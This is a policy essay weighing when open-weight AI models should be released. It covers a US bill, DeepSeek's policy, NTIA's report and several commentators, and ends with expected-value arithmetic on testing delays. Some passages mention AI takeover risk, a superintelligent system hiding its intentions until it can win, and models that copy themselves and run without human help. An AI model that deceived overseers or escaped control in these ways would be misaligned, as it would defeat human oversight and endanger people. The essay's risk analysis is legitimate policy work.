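A recent US bill and a recent DeepSeek policy put the burden of proof on opposite sides, so they differ on whether a model can be released if its safety review is unfinished. The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable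 model weights* (2026), DeepSeek's December policy keeps a model closed if it reaches the frontier in a risk area, unless the company can document a safe distance from its red lines.

A company can adopt DeepSeek's rule for itself, but courts might strike down an American law that imposed it. The film-censorship protections that Vagle wants to extend to model weights put the burden of proof on the government.

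### Release unless there is confident evidence

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary from August 2025, proposes permitting powerful open models by default. A government could restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce, and if the evidence met a minimum level of confidence.

One reason is that vague rules hurt open developers more than closed ones. A company that hosts its model can comply with a licence or an export control because it knows who its customers are. A developer that publishes weights could become liable for what strangers do with them, and might not be able to tell in advance what a court would consider reasonable care. The commentary predicts that such a developer will keep its best models closed. Everyone else would then depend on a few companies for the strongest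 AI, a situation the commentary calls "digital feudalism".

Another reason is that others besides developers can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious transactions, and companies that make synthetic DNA can control what they sell. The evidence of serious danger was also limited at the time. The commentary cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagreed widely about the risk of losing control of AI, and that AI's effect on the balance between cyberattack and defence was unclear.

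The commentary said that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That is now hard to say about hacking, because GLM-5.3 has built complete attacks in tests, but the evidence about biological weapons is still thin.

The commentary also says that we wouldn't accept restrictions on groceries or electricity without compelling evidence of harm. But nobody can recall published weights the way a supermarket can recall contaminated lettuce. We also make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, even if nobody has evidence that it is dangerous.

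Requiring confident evidence to stop a release can also discourage testing. If only the developer has the model, its easiest way to avoid a restriction is not to test. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for only 3.6 percent, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Some of the companies may have tested more than they published.

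The commentary addresses this problem by allowing governments, if necessary, to require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes, and document why they decided to publish. Because developers would still face substantial oversight, the high standard for restrictions is much easier to accept.

### Duties for whoever is in control

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, objects that the debate treats publication as the only decision that matters. Several people make choices that can prevent harm, and he would make each of them responsible for the choices they control.

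| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, testing and the decision to publish |
| Hosting site | Checks on files and information about where they came from |
| Product builder | Which data and tools the model can reach, and which actions need a person's approval |
| User | Deliberate misuse |

Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He now thinks this is the wrong approach, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose AI model has too many uses for that. He prefers the way governments regulate driving. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves an obviously drunk customer who later hurts somebody.

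Blocking a release would be a rare exception. Buytaert would allow it only if rules for products and their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time, and only if the government had clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions was yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people already have?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger?

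He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparably systemic, and he explicitly excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. So his test could never block the release of an image model on the grounds that people use it to make sexual images of strangers, even though this is the best-documented harm from open models. He would presumably address that harm by imposing duties on hosting sites and users.

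Dividing responsibility works well when the people along the chain want to prevent harm. A hospital that builds an AI assistant has good reason to limit what the assistant can delete. But a criminal who downloads a model is both the product builder and the user, and won't restrict his own use. The developer may then be the last person in the chain who both controls the model and wants to prevent harm. Buytaert accepts this argument for catastrophic harm, and calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed his threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

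His question about whether blocking would help creates a problem when several countries ask it separately. The United States might decide that a block is pointless because China will allow a similar model, while China decides the same about the United States. Both would be right, and both models would be released. The question works better if governments also ask what they could achieve together.

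### Monitoring without restriction

The US government gave its most thorough answer in July 2024, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Drawing on 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting future models. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

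This was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2024, when NTIA found that no model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. But as NTIA acknowledged, the main weakness of its approach is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model has been released.

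Its remedy was to watch the best closed models for early signs of what open models could probably do months or years later, and to have the government measure the delay. This has worked rather well for hacking. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview could build complete attacks before Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could, so anyone watching closed models had some warning. But the warning was of limited use to the US government, which has no authority over Z.ai.

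The government's ability to monitor has become less certain. NTIA expected monitoring to take significant investment, but CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its September findings on GLM-5.3 did become public, so it hasn't stopped testing open models. But outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justifies a restriction if they can't read it.

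The government also reviews some models before release, but apparently not American open ones. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ramkumar (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal, in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, that under the guidelines the government asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills to submit them for testing. The details are uncertain because the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

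If Ramkumar's account is right, officials examine models that a company could still withdraw but exempt open models, which can't be withdrawn once released. The exemption does little harm while American open models are well behind the frontier, and a voluntary American review wouldn't cover Chinese ones anyway. But Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. If American open models catch up with the frontier, the exemption will cover the models that most need testing.

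DeepSeek's policy is closer to what NTIA had in mind, since it compares each new model with existing open and closed ones. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and its own staff decide whether the margin of safety is large enough. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek hasn't announced that it will close any particular model, so we don't yet know how strictly it will apply the policy.

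### When release becomes too costly

Someone can expect an open release to kill a large number of people and still think it might be worth it. The LessWrong post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, written in 2025 soon after Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4, makes this argument about models that can significantly help amateurs produce biological weapons.

The author estimates that open models at this level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had the ability. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people. The author puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000, so reaching 100,000 would take a chance of about 0.33% or a deadlier pandemic.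 The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, and one commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large, so the release would be a mistake for this reason alone.

But the author is much more worried about an AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control to AI systems, and puts the chance at roughly 30 percent. Open weights might reduce this risk by letting safety researchers outside the big companies retrain the models and study their internal workings, and by giving the public a better idea of what AI can do. The author thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

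The post puts expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20 percent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, so one year of releases would break even if it reduced those deaths by only 0.006 percent. Nobody could measure an effect that small. Open weights could also help outsiders build more powerful AI sooner, which the author thinks is probably bad, and an equally small effect in that direction would reverse the conclusion. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on a judgement about which effect is larger.

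Commenters also questioned the benefits. One found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest models, and said they mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing only small models and withholding the most dangerous weights. The author replied that researchers would probably use somewhat larger models over time, but conceded in the post that the case for release would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

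The author doesn't campaign for release, which would mean paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but also thinks that people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against it. Release would probably become harmful on balance once models could do either of these things:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast
- copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help

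The author is less certain about a third ability, speeding up research into new biological weapons, but thinks it would probably also justify blocking a release.

This threshold is unusual because it allows the release of models that could contribute to a pandemic but forbids models that might never help a terrorist. It makes sense only if takeover is a serious possibility. Someone who thinks it isn't should use the earlier calculation, which counts against release at a much lower level of capability.

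The author also wants developers to remove virology from the training data of models they plan to publish, which might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. Developers are also asked to press for better screening of DNA orders, because screening with serious checks on customers could remove most of the risk at the amateur stage. Both measures are worth taking however the larger argument is resolved.

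### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects that open weights will eventually prove unsustainable, but he would wait until this is obvious before acting. His argument is mainly political. He says people hate making sacrifices to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, but after the first small disaster they demand action, often too much of it, as with 9/11 and COVID-19. Campaigning early therefore takes a lot of resources and usually fails, so he would save it for dangers where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

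He thinks AI takeover is a danger of this kind, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He thinks hacking is not, and, with less confidence, that bioterrorism isn't either, because he expects the early attacks to be modest enough to serve as warnings. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero.

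Alexander concedes that biological attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no modest attack comes before a major one. But he thinks AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

The chance that an attempted attack gives warning before AI becomes much more dangerous depends on how often attacks are attempted and how quickly AI improves. Suppose AI takes one year to go from doubling the effectiveness of a biological attack to multiplying it by a thousand. If attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in that year, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. If AI makes attempts four times as common, that chance falls to e^(−2), or about 14 percent. But if AI also improves four times as fast, so that the interval lasts only three months, the chance goes back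 up to 61 percent. These numbers are invented, but a warning becomes more likely only if attempts increase by a larger factor than the interval shrinks, and nobody knows whether they will.

People would also have to recognise the warning. If the attacker ran the model privately, investigators might not realise that AI had played a part in a small anthrax attack. Governments may also react less than Alexander expects. He cites the attack on Hugging Face as another example of the pattern he describes, but the White House guidelines that followed in August were voluntary and exempted American open models. That is weak evidence against him, since nobody died and the attackers ran on closed models.

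Alexander's advice is mostly for activists, who have limited goodwill to draw on and face a strong coalition. For an official who already has the power to delay a release, the main question is whether the delay would do more good than harm.

### What six months of testing is worth

Suppose publishing a model's weights would be worth $50 million a month to its users, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a hidden ability that would lead to $10 billion of harm. Six months of testing would reveal the ability if it exists, and the developer would then keep the model closed.

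Waiting costs $300 million (6 × $50 million) and saves an expected $500 million (5 percent of $10 billion). The test is therefore worth doing even though the model is 95 percent likely to be safe.

| Chance of the hidden ability | Cost of waiting | Expected harm avoided | Net effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 million | $500 million | Gain of $200 million |
| 3% | $300 million | $300 million | None |
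| 2% | $300 million | $200 million | Loss of $100 million |

It would be very hard to tell a 2 percent chance from a 5 percent chance before testing. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises the mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk" and recommends examining how a disaster would actually happen instead. For a release, that would mean asking which attackers could use the ability and what would stop them. This is good advice, but an official who follows it still has to decide whether to delay the release, even without naming a probability.

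Low confidence in an estimate isn't automatically a reason to release, either. If officials think the chance that a model is dangerous is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent, the average is 5 percent, and waiting for a test is still better than releasing now. If they think it is equally likely to be zero or 5 percent, the average is 2.5 percent, and releasing now is better. A demand for "confident evidence" is therefore ambiguous. It could reasonably mean good evidence that the risk is large enough to justify a test. If it means good evidence that the model is dangerous, it would rule out the test even in the 5 percent case, because the test is meant to provide that evidence.

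The example leaves out a lot. Testing can miss the danger, and if it reveals the ability only half the time, the expected saving falls to $250 million, which is less than the cost of waiting. Testing can also raise false alarms. Suppose the model would be useful for two years, so that closing it after the test loses another $900 million of benefits. If one safe model in ten fails the test, the expected loss is about $86 million. Closing dangerous models adds an expected loss of $45 million, since honest users lose access to them too. Even if testing catches every dangerous model, these two losses reduce the gain from waiting from $200 million to about $70 million.

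Rivals can also reduce both the expected saving from waiting and the expected cost. Suppose there is an even chance that another developer will publish an equally dangerous model after three months. The expected saving halves to $250 million. The expected cost falls to $225 million, because users could switch to the rival's model for the last three months. Waiting is still worthwhile, but only by $25 million.

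The developer could also test for less than six months. Suppose the first three months of testing would reveal the ability 80 percent of the time. They would cost $150 million and save $400 million. The last three months would cost the same but save only $100 million more, so the developer should stop after three months and publish if testing has found nothing. A fixed period for every model, like the bill's 30 days, is easier to enforce but will be too long for some models and too short for others.

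A permanent block needs much stronger evidence than a delay. With the same numbers, never publishing the model would lose two years of benefits, or $1.2 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of the $10 billion harm were above 12 percent. For a six-month test, the threshold is a little over 3 percent. The high standards that Buytaert and the AI Frontiers commentary propose are therefore more reasonable for a permanent block than for a short delay. But a government that kept extending the delay could end up imposing a permanent block without meeting the higher standard.
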